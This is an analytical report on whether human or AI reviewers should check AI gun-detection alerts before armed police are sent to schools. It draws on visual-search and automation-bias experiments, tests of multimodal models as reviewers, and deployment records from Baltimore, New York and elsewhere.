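| High: 50 | Low: 1 | −39.5 | 6.9 | **8.7** |
| High: 50 | High: 50 | −39.5 | **2.3** | −0.1 |

Immediate dispatch is best only when a false armed response does little harm and seconds matter a great deal. If a false response is dangerous, sending officers on every raw alert is much worse than ignoring all alerts, because the harm from responding to 99 false alerts outweighs the benefit of responding to the one real gun. Two checks are best when the harm is high and time is less pressing, but only if the checks are independent. A second reviewer who copied the first would lower the score in that row from 6.9 to 6.8.

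The choice depends on the size of B relative to H. If a ten-second check reduces the benefit by 1%, immediate dispatch is better only when B is more than about 1,600 times H. If the check halves the benefit, the threshold falls to 180 times H. If, for illustration, every response to a real gun saved one life and one false armed response in 1,000 took one, B would be 1,000 times H, as in the first two rows. If only one real response in 50 saved a life, the ratio would fall to 20, as in the last two. Neither ratio includes the fear of a student whom officers hold at gunpoint.

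The average benefit is probably well below one life saved per real gun detected. The software also flags guns that threaten nobody. *It Flagged a Bag of Chips. It Missed the Gun*, by Safe Schools for Alex, reports that at Antioch the software detected only the armed police who came to help. An intervention can also make things worse. Riedman told IPVM, in *Weapon Detectors Won't Stop Planned Attacks, Warns K-12 School Shooting Database Founder*, that a student whom security confronts at an entrance might panic and start firing when they otherwise wouldn't have.

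The cost k is small for one alert but adds up over many. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (Erbacher, 2022) describes an extreme case, in which software checks every packet of data entering a large computer network. If the software wrongly flags 0.37% of packets and an analyst can handle 12 alerts an hour, each shift needs almost 37,000 analysts. Gun alerts are far fewer. Reviewing the 10,000 gun alerts in the example would take 833 hours at 12 an hour, or about 14 hours at five seconds each. Having too few reviewers also increases t, because alerts wait in a queue.

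### What seconds are worth

Someone who wants officers sent immediately can accept this arithmetic and still argue that it undervalues time. Most false responses end without an injury, whereas a shooter can kill several people in less than a minute. Delay does harm only in the alerts that matter most, and a check that holds up the call by ten seconds delays the police by ten seconds, however far away they are. Reviewers will also dismiss some real guns, and nobody may be looking when the shooting starts.

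The greatest gain would come from an alert sent after someone has drawn a gun but before they fire. Vendors promise such alerts. Omnilert advertised that it could detect a weapon "before a shot is fired", according to a lawsuit over the Antioch shooting that Futurism describes. Sentinel Security tells schools that an alert within seconds can be "the difference between a contained incident and a tragedy". If the vendors are right, c is very high in those first seconds, and even a short check does serious harm.

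Riedman doubts that early notice adds much. "I've never seen a school shooting where there was a lack of notification," he told Ars Technica, as Futurism reports. People hear the shots and call for help, so an alert helps only by reaching the police before those calls. Suppose the software flags a gun four seconds before the first shot, and the first 911 call gets through 30 seconds after that shot. The alert has a 34-second head start, and a five-second check leaves 29 seconds of it. A two-minute check loses all 34 seconds but no more, because callers have already reached the police. The harm from delay therefore stops growing once someone else raises the alarm, provided that dispatchers don't doubt the callers because a reviewer has yet to confirm the alert.

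The four-second figure comes from Max Schachter, whose son Alex died in the 2018 shooting at Marjory Stoneman Douglas High School in Parkland, Florida. He writes for Safe Schools for Alex that the camera at Antioch "had 4 seconds", while the student had left warning signs online for months. He wants districts to weigh detection systems against counselors and threat assessment teams. Police cannot arrive within four seconds, whether or not someone checks the detection first, although a door might lock in that time.

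Head starts of a few seconds may be typical. In *I study school shootings*, Riedman describes the most common school shooting as one in which a teenager who habitually carries a gun in a backpack fires it during a fight. A camera can't see that gun until the teenager takes it out. The software could have much more time if someone walked across a parking lot with a rifle. Officers might then arrive before the first shot, and a five-second check would rarely change whether they did, but a two-minute check might.

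Riedman's remark doesn't settle the dispute, because it concerns only shootings that took place and so leaves out any that an early alert prevented. A school can also receive notice of a shooting too late. But the vendors' case is weak too, since Undark reports little or no empirical evidence that AI detection has prevented a shooting in a real setting such as a school. What is known favors a short check over no check, though it doesn't justify a slow one. If an alert comes only a few seconds before a shooting, officers will arrive after the shooting starts with or without a check, and if it comes much earlier, a check of a few seconds uses up little of the head start.

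### Matching the check to the response

The discussion so far has considered only whether to send armed officers, but a school can start with milder responses and go further as the evidence improves. A harmful response needs more certainty than a mild one. In medicine, doctors may treat malaria when it isn't very probable, because it kills quickly, but they want near certainty before giving a patient chemotherapy, according to *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine*. Doctors also need less certainty when treatment is cheap. *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?* notes that where malaria is common and no test is available, fever alone justifies treating a child.

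Looking at a live camera takes a few seconds and cannot hurt anyone, so it needs no prior check. It also provides new evidence, which a second look at the same still would not. If the camera shows that the person is eating chips, the reviewer can close the alert without sending anyone.

Locking doors helps only if it happens quickly. Suppose that a false lockdown does one point of harm, that locking the doors against a real gun prevents 300 points of harm, and that a ten-second check beforehand loses half of that benefit. With the same 1% chance of a gun, checking first would avoid about 0.9 points of harm but lose about 1.6 points of benefit, so the school should lock the doors first and check afterwards. Frequent alerts could change this result, because with 99 false lockdowns for every real gun, students might become frightened or stop taking lockdowns seriously. Locking the outside doors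 quietly does much less harm than announcing an intruder to the whole school, and it's less likely to shut students in with someone already inside.

When the object in an alert looks harmless but nobody is sure, a nearby staff member can ask the student what they are holding. This isn't suitable once a reviewer has confirmed the alert, because even a 16% chance of meeting a gun is too high for an unarmed adult. Someone should therefore look at the picture before deciding whether to send anyone.

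Armed dispatch needs the most checking because a mistake can kill. In SecurityInfoWatch's *Can AI Technology Really Stop School Violence Before It Happens?*, Guy Bliesner, a school safety analyst for the state of Idaho, said that in many false alerts, schools may not have reviewed the data properly "before they decided to call out the cavalry". He compared relying solely on AI to relying solely on a fire alarm, which also goes off for no reason fairly regularly. Schools can tolerate false fire alarms because people usually just walk outside, and a false gun alert would be as easy to tolerate if it only led someone to check a live camera.

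| Response | Main harm if the alert is false | Check beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Look at a live camera | A few seconds of staff time | None |
| Lock doors | Disruption and fear | None, or one quick look |
| Send a nearby staff member | An intrusive question | One look, to rule out an obvious gun |
| Send armed officers | Injury or death | One check with new evidence, such as a clip or live view; a second independent one if time allows |

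Notifying officers during the review can still save time, as long as the dispatcher tells them that nobody has confirmed a gun and that they should wait nearby for the result. If the check ends before they arrive, it doesn't delay the response. At Kenwood, the review took less time than the drive, so officers who had left at the first alert would still have been on the road when the reviewers cancelled it. They would have had to receive the cancellation before they reached the student.

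## Experiments on human reviewers and on AI models used as reviewers

The calculations in the previous section assumed that a reviewer confirms 95% of real guns and 5% of false alerts. No published experiment appears to have measured either rate for gun alerts. But researchers have often tested how well people find knives in luggage, tumours in mammograms or attackers on surveillance screens, and whether people correct a machine that is wrong. These experiments suggest that the 95% rate for real guns may be optimistic.

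### Missing what is rarely there

In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures. When half the pictures contained a tool, the volunteers missed 7% of the tools. When only one picture in 100 contained a tool, they missed 30% and were much quicker to answer that there was no tool. This tendency to miss targets more often when they are rare is called the low-prevalence effect. It matters here because only one alert in 100 was real in the earlier example.

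Later experiments found the same pattern in tasks closer to security work:

| Who searched, and for what | Missed when targets were rare | Missed when targets were more common |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteers, for tools in cluttered pictures | 30% (1 picture in 100) | 7% (1 in 2) |
| Volunteers, for threats in X-ray images of luggage | 46% (1 image in 50) | 20% (1 in 2) |
| Radiologists, for breast cancer | 30% (ordinary clinic work) | 12% (1 case in 2) |
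| Participants watching simulated camera feeds, for attackers | 45% (2 events in two hours) | 25% (25 events in two hours) |
| Players of a phone game, for banned items in luggage | 73% (items that appeared less than 0.15% of the time) | 8% (items that appeared more than 1% of the time) |

Professionals also miss more when targets are rare. WBUR (2011) reports that radiologists at the Brigham hospital in Boston read the same 100 cases twice, once during their normal work, where cancer is rare, and once in a single sitting. In the sitting, they found cancers that they had missed in the clinic. Wolfe warned that the 30% figure doesn't measure how well these radiologists normally perform, because the set contained many difficult cases, but the comparison still holds because the cases were the same both times. Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013), in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport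 checkpoint screeners*, tested 125 new American screeners and found that they also missed more threats when threats were rare.

The experiment with camera feeds is the closest to school security. According to FMLink's *Carnegie Mellon* (2013), most of the events that participants missed were blatant, such as someone brandishing a knife. But the participants watched several cameras for two hours without help, whereas someone reviewing gun alerts receives a single image in which the software has already marked the suspicious object.

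The phone game Airport Scanner provides data on how people search for targets that are rarer than a laboratory can easily make them. Of its 78 banned items, 30 appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. That rarity is realistic. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) puts the prevalence of targets in cancer screening and airport baggage checks well below 1%. But players risk nothing by missing an item, so their miss rate is little evidence of how often professionals miss targets.

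Whether the effect carries over to gun alerts depends on why people miss rare targets. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, a review of research on baggage screening, describes two causes. People look at fewer of the objects in each picture, and they demand stronger evidence before they report a target. The box around a suspected gun should largely remove the first problem, but not the second. A reviewer who has dismissed 200 alerts in a row because the objects were phones may need a very clear picture before confirming a gun.

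More viewing time may not solve this. *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* concludes that people searching moving scenes miss rare targets because they need stronger evidence before they respond to an object (a higher activation threshold), not because they give up sooner (a lower quitting threshold). If the same is true of surveillance clips, reviewers may watch a clip to the end and still dismiss a gun.

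Some experiments found the opposite tendency. In *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change in Human Judgment*, Levari and colleagues (2018) showed people one dot at a time and asked whether it was blue. As blue dots became rarer, people began to call purple dots blue. Reviewing a single marked object is more like judging a single dot than like searching a cluttered picture, so reviewers who rarely see guns might start confirming phones as guns.

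Feedback seems to determine whether people become stricter or more lenient about what they count as a rare target. In *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions* (Lyu, Levari and colleagues, 2021), people who learned after each answer whether it was right became stricter, while those who received no feedback became more lenient. Gun-alert reviewers probably get lopsided feedback. They are likely to hear about it if they send police to a student holding a phone, but may never find out if they dismiss a real gun that nobody fires. This could make them stricter, but no experiment seems to have tested it.

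If the reviewer missed 30% of real guns instead of 5%, some of the earlier results would change. Where a false response and a short delay both do little harm, one check would no longer be the best choice, because its value would fall from 9.3 points to 6.9, below the 9.0 for sending officers at once. Where a false response is dangerous but a short delay does little harm, the value of one check would fall from 6.9 to 4.4, still far better than −39.5 for no check. The low-prevalence effect is therefore a reason to improve reviewers' work, but not to send armed officers on every raw alert.

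### Believing the software too much or too little

A reviewer can wrongly dismiss a real gun that the software detected. Reviewers are also prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking. *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews the research and distinguishes errors of omission, in which people overlook a problem because the machine didn't flag it, from errors of commission, in which people follow a machine's wrong advice. The review found automation bias in both experts and novices, and in both teams and individuals. Training and instructions did not prevent it.

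Studies have also found that people monitor automation less carefully when other tasks compete for their attention. A school administrator who receives an alert during a meeting may therefore be more likely to accept it than an analyst whose only job is to review alerts. Much of this research used simulated cockpits and control rooms, where the operator often has to consult other instruments to discover the machine's error. A gun-alert reviewer already has the evidence on the screen and may recognize a bag of chips at a glance. When the image is blurry, the box and the word "gun" could influence the reviewer much more.

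People can also trust a machine too little. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025) analyzed answers from 373 members of the public recruited online. Each participant read ten accounts of events such as a car accident or a missed deadline, half of them lies. Each account came with a rating from a lie-detection AI, from −50 for a confident verdict of lying to +50 for a confident verdict of truth. The researchers had made up the AI and its ratings. They told one group that the AI was 89% accurate and the other that it was 54% accurate. Participants then gave their own rating on the same scale.

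When the AI rated an account as a lie, participants moved the rating an average of 19 points towards "true", but when it rated an account as true, they moved it only five points towards "lie". They also changed the rating more when the AI was more confident that an account was a lie. Part of that pattern may come from the scale, because someone who prefers moderate ratings will end up further from −45 than from −5, even if they agree that the account is a lie.

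Caution about extreme ratings can't explain the whole result, because participants also made the answers less accurate. Loconte and colleagues measured accuracy by the area under the curve, or AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen true account gets a more truthful rating than a randomly chosen lie. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The more accurate AI scored 0.90 alone, but participants who saw its ratings scored only 0.76. If they had only moved its ratings closer to the middle, the AUC would have stayed near 0.9, so they must often have changed "lie" to "true" or the reverse. With the less accurate AI, participants scored 0.57 against 0.54 for the AI alone, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

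The task differs considerably from reviewing a gun alert. Participants received no reward for accuracy, their mistakes harmed nobody, and they took about 49 seconds per account. People are also very poor at detecting lies, and the participants who thought they were better at it than the AI tended to depart further from its ratings. People may well be better than the software at telling a phone from a gun, at least when the picture is clear.

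Whether the reviewer or the AI is better at the task probably matters more than whether people trust machines in general. Loconte and colleagues cite a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, which found that people and AI together tended to do better than either alone on tasks where people were better than the AI, but that adding people tended to make the result worse where the AI was better. The same reviewer might therefore improve decisions about large, clear images and worsen those about a pistol a few pixels wide, which a single average accuracy rate would not show.

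The harm of a false accusation could also affect reviewers' decisions. Loconte and colleagues suggest that it made participants hesitate to call someone a liar. Confirming a gun is a much more serious accusation, but dismissing a real gun could let people die, so reviewers have reasons to err in either direction. Which way they lean probably depends on whether their employer blames them more for missing a gun or for wrongly confirming one.

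### Alarms that are usually false

Alarm fatigue occurs when frequent false alarms lead people to ignore later alarms or respond more slowly. In *Human probability matching behaviour in response to alarms of varying reliability* (Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, 1995), students worked on a task while alarms sounded. Depending on the group, 25%, 50% or 75% of the alarms were genuine. About nine in ten students responded to roughly the same percentage of alarms as were genuine, so those with the least reliable alarms ignored most of them.

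If people did the same with alerts of which 1% are real, they would ignore almost all of them. But 1% is well outside the range the experiment tested, and a professional reviewer has no other task to return to. Wickens and colleagues (2009), in *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System*, found no sign of alarm fatigue in the records of working air traffic controllers, although nearly half the alerts were false. The false alerts may have had so little effect because the controllers had radar and could check for themselves whether two aircraft were too close.

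For gun alerts, the greater risk may therefore lie with people outside the review desk. A principal or police officer who receives alerts "for awareness" has other work and usually can't bring up the live camera. After 30 false alerts, they may stop opening the messages, including the cancellations. Sending alerts only after review would reduce the number they see, but it would also make them more likely to believe each one, which is dangerous when the reviewer is wrong.

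### How a wrong report affects officers

Paul Taylor (2020), in *Dispatch Priming and the Police Decision to Use Deadly Force*, tested how a dispatcher's description affects an officer's decision to shoot. He put 306 working police officers through a filmed encounter in a firearms simulator. All of them heard that they were responding to a possible trespass. One group also heard that the man appeared to be holding a gun, another heard that he appeared to be talking on a phone, and a third heard nothing about an object. During the encounter, the man quickly pulled something out.

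When the object was a phone, about 60% of the officers who had heard about a gun fired at the man. Between a quarter and a third of those who had heard nothing about an object fired, and fewer than 10% of those who had heard about a phone did. The officers all saw the same man make the same movement, so the difference came from what they had heard beforehand.

Taylor's experiment shows how a wrongly confirmed alert could make an armed response more dangerous. In the earlier example, five out of six alerts that one reviewer confirms are false. If the dispatcher reports each as a man with a gun, officers will usually arrive with a false description, and it's the one that led to the most mistaken shootings in the experiment. The percentages don't predict how often police would shoot after a false AI alert, because Taylor chose an encounter in which the man makes a sudden, ambiguous movement,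 and most people whom police approach don't. Officers in a simulator also can't take cover behind a real wall or wait for colleagues.

The officers who heard about a phone made far fewer of these mistakes than those who heard nothing, so a correction could do more than undo the effect of the original error. If a reviewer notices after dispatch that the object looks like a phone, the dispatcher should tell officers immediately. A wrong correction could endanger them, though, so the dispatcher should pass on the doubt rather than say the person is unarmed. Taylor did not test a message such as "software flagged a possible gun and nobody has confirmed it". A new experiment could usefully include one, because it is often the most accurate description of what the police know.

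### AI models as reviewers

A vendor could also have a second AI model check whether the image or clip in an alert shows a gun. If the model handles each alert separately, the previous 200 false alerts can't affect its answer. It doesn't get bored, but it can still describe things that aren't in the image or clip.

Mustafa and Husain (2026), in *From Weapons to Events*, measured how often this happens with police body-worn video. They used 27 public recordings from 16 British police forces, totalling 118 minutes. Four systems transcribed the speech in each recording and listed the events with start and end times. Three were general-purpose models that process video and sound together, and the fourth was the researchers' own combination of separate models for pictures and sound. GPT-5 then sorted the events from every system into 16 types, such as Taser use and handcuffing, without seeing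 the footage.

| System | Reported events that the footage did not support | Speech assigned to the wrong speaker | Event F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mustafa and Husain's combination | 13.6% | 27.7% | 63.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14.2% | 30.8% | 60.6 |
| Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus | 21.7% | 36.2% | 52.0 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano Omni | 29.5% | 47.6% | 49.7 |

Event F1 is a score out of 100 that falls when a system misses events or reports wrong ones. The share of unsupported events is the most relevant column for gun alerts, because confirming a gun that isn't there is the same kind of error. Even for the best system, about one in seven reported events was unsupported.

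The systems did worse on recordings that were mostly shouting or crowd noise, where their F1 scores ranged from 37.8 to 49.7, and worse on long recordings than on short ones. When Mustafa and Husain removed the sound model from their own combination, F1 fell from 63.1 to 56.5, but the share of unsupported events barely changed, at 13.9%. On this small set, adding sound did more to help the system find events than to prevent unsupported ones.

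Another AI model, Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro, decided whether the footage supported each event. To test it, two people labelled 100 events without seeing its answers, and settled their disagreements. The model agreed with them on 96. It rejected three of the 75 events they considered supported and accepted one of the 25 they considered unsupported. It therefore wrongly accepted 4% of unsupported events, but with only 25 of them, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.7% to 19.5%.

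That range is too wide to show how useful a machine checker would be. Suppose a model confirmed 96% of the real guns in the earlier example. If it also confirmed 4% of the false alerts, about one in five of its confirmed alerts would be real. If it confirmed 19.5% of the false alerts, only one in 21 would be. The judge's test also had three supported events for every unsupported one, whereas false gun alerts may outnumber real ones by 99 to one. Researchers would need to test a checker on thousands of false alerts to estimate precisely how often it wrongly confirms them.

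The recordings also limit the comparison. Only two of the 27 contain a firearms incident. News outlets published 24 of the 27, often in edited form, and the training data of hosted models may have included the footage or reports about it. AI models drafted the reference list of events and people then corrected it, so some events may be missing. An officer's body camera films a struggle from close up, while a school camera may show a small figure across a parking lot.

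Mustafa and Husain also tested software that matches photographs of seized knives to a catalogue of 543 types. Its score for ranking the right matches near the top fell from 86.5 out of 100 on moderately difficult photographs to 65.3 on hard ones, which had unusual angles, poor light or partly hidden knives. It sometimes focused on other metal objects, such as axes. Weapons in surveillance footage are often just as hard to see, so a checker's results on clear images would be a poor guide to its performance on that footage.

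A second model that receives the same blurred still may not be an independent check. The two fire detectors in the previous section erred on similar images, and Mustafa and Husain acknowledge that their judge may share weaknesses with the systems it assessed. A vendor could measure independence by sending the same false alerts to its human analysts and a candidate model. If each confirms 5% of the false alerts and their errors are independent, both should confirm about 25 in 10,000. If both confirm 300, the second reviewer adds much less protection than expected from its own error rate.

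Speed may be less of an obstacle. The four systems took between 24 and 39 seconds to process a minute of footage. At that rate, a ten-second clip would take about 4 to 6.5 seconds, although some of the processing time may not depend on the clip's length. A model could therefore review the clip at the same time as a person.

Deciding what to do when the reviewer and the model disagree is harder. If the model could cancel alerts by itself, it would miss some real guns that a person might have recognized, and if it could confirm them, it would send police to objects it had misidentified. It would be safer to respond to a disagreement by checking a live camera or asking a second person. Mustafa and Husain want people to check every event a system reports against the footage before it enters a record. They also warn that an automated check can make a wrong output look verified. A "confirmed by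 AI" label could therefore increase the automation bias that the second model was supposed to correct.

### Designs that could help reviewers

Some of the best evidence supports using test images. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways to help people find rare targets, including forcing them to slow down. The only one that worked was giving people short bursts of pictures in which targets were common, telling them whether each answer was right, and then returning them to pictures in which targets were rare. Such a burst also helped the new airport screeners.

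Short bursts of test images suit gun alerts better than test images spread evenly through the day. With 100 real guns among 10,000 alerts, a vendor would have to add 1,000 test images of guns for one image in ten to show a gun, and untrained people still miss many targets at that rate. Raising the share to half would take 9,800. A reviewer could instead judge 40 images at the start of a shift, half with guns, and see the correct answers. But the bursts also increased false alarms. If they led a reviewer to confirm 10% of false alerts instead of 5%, the chance that a confirmed alert is real would fall from 16% to 9%.

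Occasional test images during a shift can also measure how well reviewers perform. Airports do this with threat image projection, software that inserts a picture of a weapon into the X-ray image of a real bag and records whether the screener notices it. In 1,184 covert tests, people tried to smuggle prohibited items past 474 screeners, and the screeners' scores on projected images predicted who would catch the items. Reliable scores required about 100 projected images per screener, and the images couldn't be too easy. Unlike airports, a gun-alert desk would need a safeguard to ensure that a test image never triggers a call to police.

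The experiments also favour having two people judge separately. One of the seven remedies, letting two searchers work together on the same pictures, did not help. One may defer to the other, or each may rely on the other to be careful. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* compared double screening, in which two people examine each case, with inserting test cases, and inserting test cases did not lead to more targets being found. If a vendor can afford a second reviewer, it should therefore hide the first reviewer's answer until the second has decided. It also needs a rule for disagreements. Requiring both to confirm stops more false alerts but misses more guns, and accepting either one's confirmation does the reverse.

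Letting people take back an answer may prevent some careless misses. When most pictures contain no target, people get used to pressing "no" and sometimes press it before they have taken in what they saw. In one experiment, observers who could correct their last answer caught such mistakes. An alert screen could keep a dismissed image visible for a few seconds with an undo button. This wouldn't delay confirmed alerts, but it would help only with slips, not when a reviewer mistakes a gun for something else.

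The case for hiding the software's confidence score is more indirect. Participants in Loconte and colleagues' experiment saw how confident the AI was and still did worse than the more accurate AI alone, so displaying confidence doesn't guarantee good decisions. But every participant saw the score, so the experiment can't show whether they would have done better without it. ShotSpotter hid its score from reviewers in 2022, which could have provided useful evidence if the company had published the reviewers' error rates before and after the change.

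Showing reviewers a clip instead of a still is probably the most useful change, because it adds new evidence. But none of the experiments here compares clips with stills, and the low-prevalence effect also occurs with moving images. A clip takes longer to watch, so a good test would measure review time as well as errors.

Researchers could test all of these designs on gun alerts without waiting for a shooting. Vendors have stored large numbers of false alerts, and they could film staged scenes with real guns on the same cameras. Researchers could mix the two, keep guns rare, and randomly assign working reviewers to see a still or a clip, with or without the score. To detect a drop in the share of guns missed from 15% to 5%, each version would need about 140 judgments of staged guns, or more if the same few reviewers made them all. At a realistic 1% prevalence, that means about 14,000 images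 per version, or nearly 20 hours of reviewing at five seconds each.

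## Records from deployed systems

Until someone runs such tests, the best evidence about working reviewers comes from the records of schools and police forces. Little of this evidence is public, and "confirmed" means something different in almost every set of records. The table lists the main counts.

| Detector and place | Period | Human review before the count? | What counted as confirmed | Result |
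|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omnilert, Baltimore County schools | From 2023 to late 2025 | Yes, by Omnilert | District reviewers decided that police were needed | Under 1% of "thousands" of alerts |
| Evolv, six Baltimore City schools | Spring 2023 | No | Staff found a weapon | 10 of about 17,500 alerts |
| Evolv, 27 Baltimore City schools | One school year, and the next up to January 2026 | No | Staff found a weapon | None, then one BB gun |
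| Evolv, New York subway | 30 days in summer 2024 | No | Police found a knife or gun | 12 knives, against 118 false alerts |
| ShotSpotter, Chicago | January 2020 to May 2021 | Yes, by ShotSpotter | Police recorded a likely gun crime | 4,556 of 50,176 alerts |
| ShotSpotter, New York | Eight months in 2022 and 2023 | Yes, by ShotSpotter | Police found physical evidence, video, a victim or a witness, made an arrest, or had a 911 call | 8% to 20% of alerts, depending on the month |

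### Gun alerts in Baltimore County

The Baltimore County figures come from a report by the state inspector general for education, which The Baltimore Banner described in November 2025. Omnilert's software examines footage from 9,500 school cameras. Staff have received thousands of alerts since the district bought the software in 2023, and fewer than 1% required notifying the police.

The 1% figure counts the alerts that reviewers validated and then reported to the police, and reviewers can be wrong about whether a gun is real. WMAR-2 News' *AI gun detection system prompts false alarm at Baltimore County high school* describes an Omnilert alert that sent police to Parkville High School, where officers searched the building and found no weapon. The AI Incident Database dates this to 7 November 2025, which may be too late for the inspector general's count, but earlier police calls could also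 have been false alarms. The share of alerts that showed real guns could therefore be far below 1%, or even zero.

The figure also doesn't measure the share of alerts that brought police to a school. District staff cancelled the Kenwood alert, so it is presumably among the 99% that didn't require police, but officers still arrived with guns drawn.

The "99% false" figure is also an inference, based on reviewers' decisions that those alerts didn't need police. Some of the alerts may have shown real guns, such as a school resource officer's pistol, which needs no response, or a student's gun that a reviewer wrongly dismissed. Most were probably false, because guns are rare in schools, but nobody outside the district appears to have rechecked the images.

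Other people saw these images before the district's reviewers did. Omnilert told CBS News that the Kenwood image "was verified and forwarded within seconds" to the district (*Baltimore County students sue over AI system*). If the company's staff reviewed alerts throughout the period, less than 1% of the alerts they forwarded required police. This is much worse than in the earlier worked example, where 16% of the alerts confirmed by one reviewer were real.

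Omnilert says it prefers to forward doubtful images. It told WMAR-2 News that its system sends "anything that could be a firearm" to trained people because missing a real gun is the worst outcome. This policy is reasonable if another reviewer makes the final decision, but under it, a detection "verified" by Omnilert is little more than a possible firearm.

Lon Engel, a lawyer for students who are suing the district, told WMAR-2 News that the county has "12 false positives a day". The station reports no source for the figure. It's unclear whether he means objects that the software flags or alerts that reach the district. Twelve alerts a day would be about 4,400 a year, or about 2,200 if they came only on 180 school days. Both totals are consistent with "thousands" since 2023, but so are many others.

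If Engel is right about alerts, each camera would produce a false one about every two years, but the district would still have to deal with 12 a day. Matthews reports an inspector general's figure that Omnilert's staff discard 96% of what the software flags. If that figure is right, the staff would see about 300 objects a day. The Kenwood review took two minutes, and at that rate the district's reviewers would spend 24 minutes a day on the 12 alerts. They would have time to look at each one carefully, though they might go years without seeing a real gun.

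### Companies' claims about their own reviewers

ZeroEyes told Undark that it has identified more than 1,000 real and fake guns. Undark doesn't report how many detections the company's analysts dismissed or how many harmless objects they confirmed as guns, so the figure doesn't show how well the analysts perform. They were right about nine times in ten if they sent out 1,100 alerts in total, but only about one time in ten if they sent out 10,000.

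Combining real and fake guns also hides the danger of detecting a fake one. Spotting a toy pistol counts as a success for the software, but armed officers who believe the toy is real may endanger the child holding it as much as if the software had mistaken a phone for a gun.

VOLT AI's chief executive, Dmitry Sokolowski, said that human review makes sure that "no false positives are actually sent out to the school or 911", according to WTOP News' *Montgomery Co. schools to pilot AI weapons detection system* (2026). He added that VOLT would never make the mistake made at Kenwood, because a person verifies each incident. But people checked the Kenwood alert too, and Omnilert's staff forwarded it.

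Sokolowski gave no counts. VOLT could support his claim by publishing how many alerts it has sent and what each object turned out to be, but it would need a long record. A company that had sent 100 alerts without a mistake could still have a true error rate of 3%.

### Entrance scanners in Baltimore City

Baltimore City's school district, which is separate from Baltimore County's, screens students with Evolv scanners. Six of its high schools tried them in spring 2023. The scanners made over 73,000 scans and issued over 17,500 alerts, and staff found ten weapons, according to WYPR's *Baltimore City considers new weapons detection system for all public high schools* (2023). That is about 0.06% of alerts, or one in 1,750, not the 1% a district spokesman gave.

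The district bought the scanners anyway and now has 53 of them in 27 high schools. At a city council hearing in January 2026, officials said the schools process 14,000 entries each morning and about 30% trigger alerts, according to CBS News' *False alarms, cost with AI weapons detection system in schools*. Nearly all the alerts were for things like laptops, cans and drink containers. The scanners found no weapons in the previous school year and one BB gun in the current one. WCBM's *Questions remain after student found with handgun inside Dunbar High School* attributes the 14,000 and 30% figures to a pilot programme, so they may not describe every school day.

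Thirty percent of 14,000 is 4,200 alerts each morning, or about 156 per school and 79 per scanner. If most students arrive within half an hour, each scanner produces an alert about every 23 seconds. If a search takes 30 seconds, one guard would need about 40 minutes to clear one scanner's alerts, so the school must add guards, let a line form or accept quicker searches. A guard who handled every alert at one scanner would make about 14,000 searches in a 180-day school year, quite possibly without finding a weapon.

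These searches also keep false alerts from reaching the police. If one alert in 1,000 led to a police call without a search, the city's schools would make about four false reports of weapons every morning. The scanners may still be an improvement on the metal detectors they replaced. The principal of the city's largest high school told WYPR that with the metal detectors, staff had to search nearly every student's bag.

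The fall in the number of weapons found is harder to explain. In the 2023 trial, staff found about one weapon per 7,300 scans. At that rate, they would find about 345 weapons in a full school year with 14,000 entries a day, but the district reported none. The scanners may not have run in every school all year, but that alone can't explain a fall to zero.

Allison Perkins-Cohen, the district's chief of staff, told the council that the scanners seem to be a deterrent. Students may have stopped bringing weapons, but the alert count would look the same under other explanations. Students may have started bringing weapons through other doors or hiding them in items that don't go through the scanner. They take binders, laptops and metal eyeglass cases out of their bags before scanning to avoid false alarms, and one student told Government Technology that he worried others could hide knives in them.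 The guards may also have become less thorough after thousands of fruitless searches. Part of the difference may come from how the finds were defined, since CBS News reports that the scanners found no weapons in that school year and WCBM reports that they found no guns.

At least one gun got into Dunbar High School, one of the six schools in the 2023 trial. On 2 February 2026, staff there received a report of a possible weapon, and school police found a student who admitted to having a handgun, according to WCBM's *Student arrested at Dunbar High School after admitting to having a handgun*. The district had not said whether he carried it through a scanner. If he did, the alert log would contain either no alert for him or one more alert that a guard had cleared.

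### The New York subway and a Bronx hospital

New York's police tried Evolv scanners at 20 subway stations for 30 days in summer 2024. They made 2,749 scans, which produced 118 false alerts and led them to 12 knives but no guns, according to ABC News' *AI-powered weapons scanners used in NYC subway found zero guns*. Police described this as a false positive rate of 4.29%, which is the share of all scans that produced a false alert. If the 12 knives were the only correct alerts, 91% of alerts (118 of 130) were false, and an officer needs this second figure when deciding how to approach someone the scanner has flagged.

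Even the 12 successes are doubtful, because police would not say whether the knives were illegal or were pocket knives that riders may carry. amNewYork reports that it's unclear whether the false alerts were for suspected knives or guns. ArcaMax calculates that police made only about 91 scans a day. Evolv did not reply to ABC News or ArcaMax.

With so few scans, finding no guns is weak evidence of whether the scanners would detect one. If one rider in 10,000 carried a gun, there would be a 76% chance that none of the 2,749 people scanned had one. Police also did not report how many riders refused a search, and someone with a gun would have had good reason to refuse.

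In an earlier use of the scanners at a Bronx hospital, even correct alerts could mislead. TechYes, a website that repeats the news outlet Hell Gate's findings from a public records request, reports 50,000 alarms from 194,000 scans over seven months. It says that 85% were false, that police officers set off most of the others, and that civilians carrying weapons caused only 295, or about one alarm in 170. These figures are second-hand, but they show why a log should record who was carrying a weapon as well as whether there was one.

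### What police found after ShotSpotter alerts

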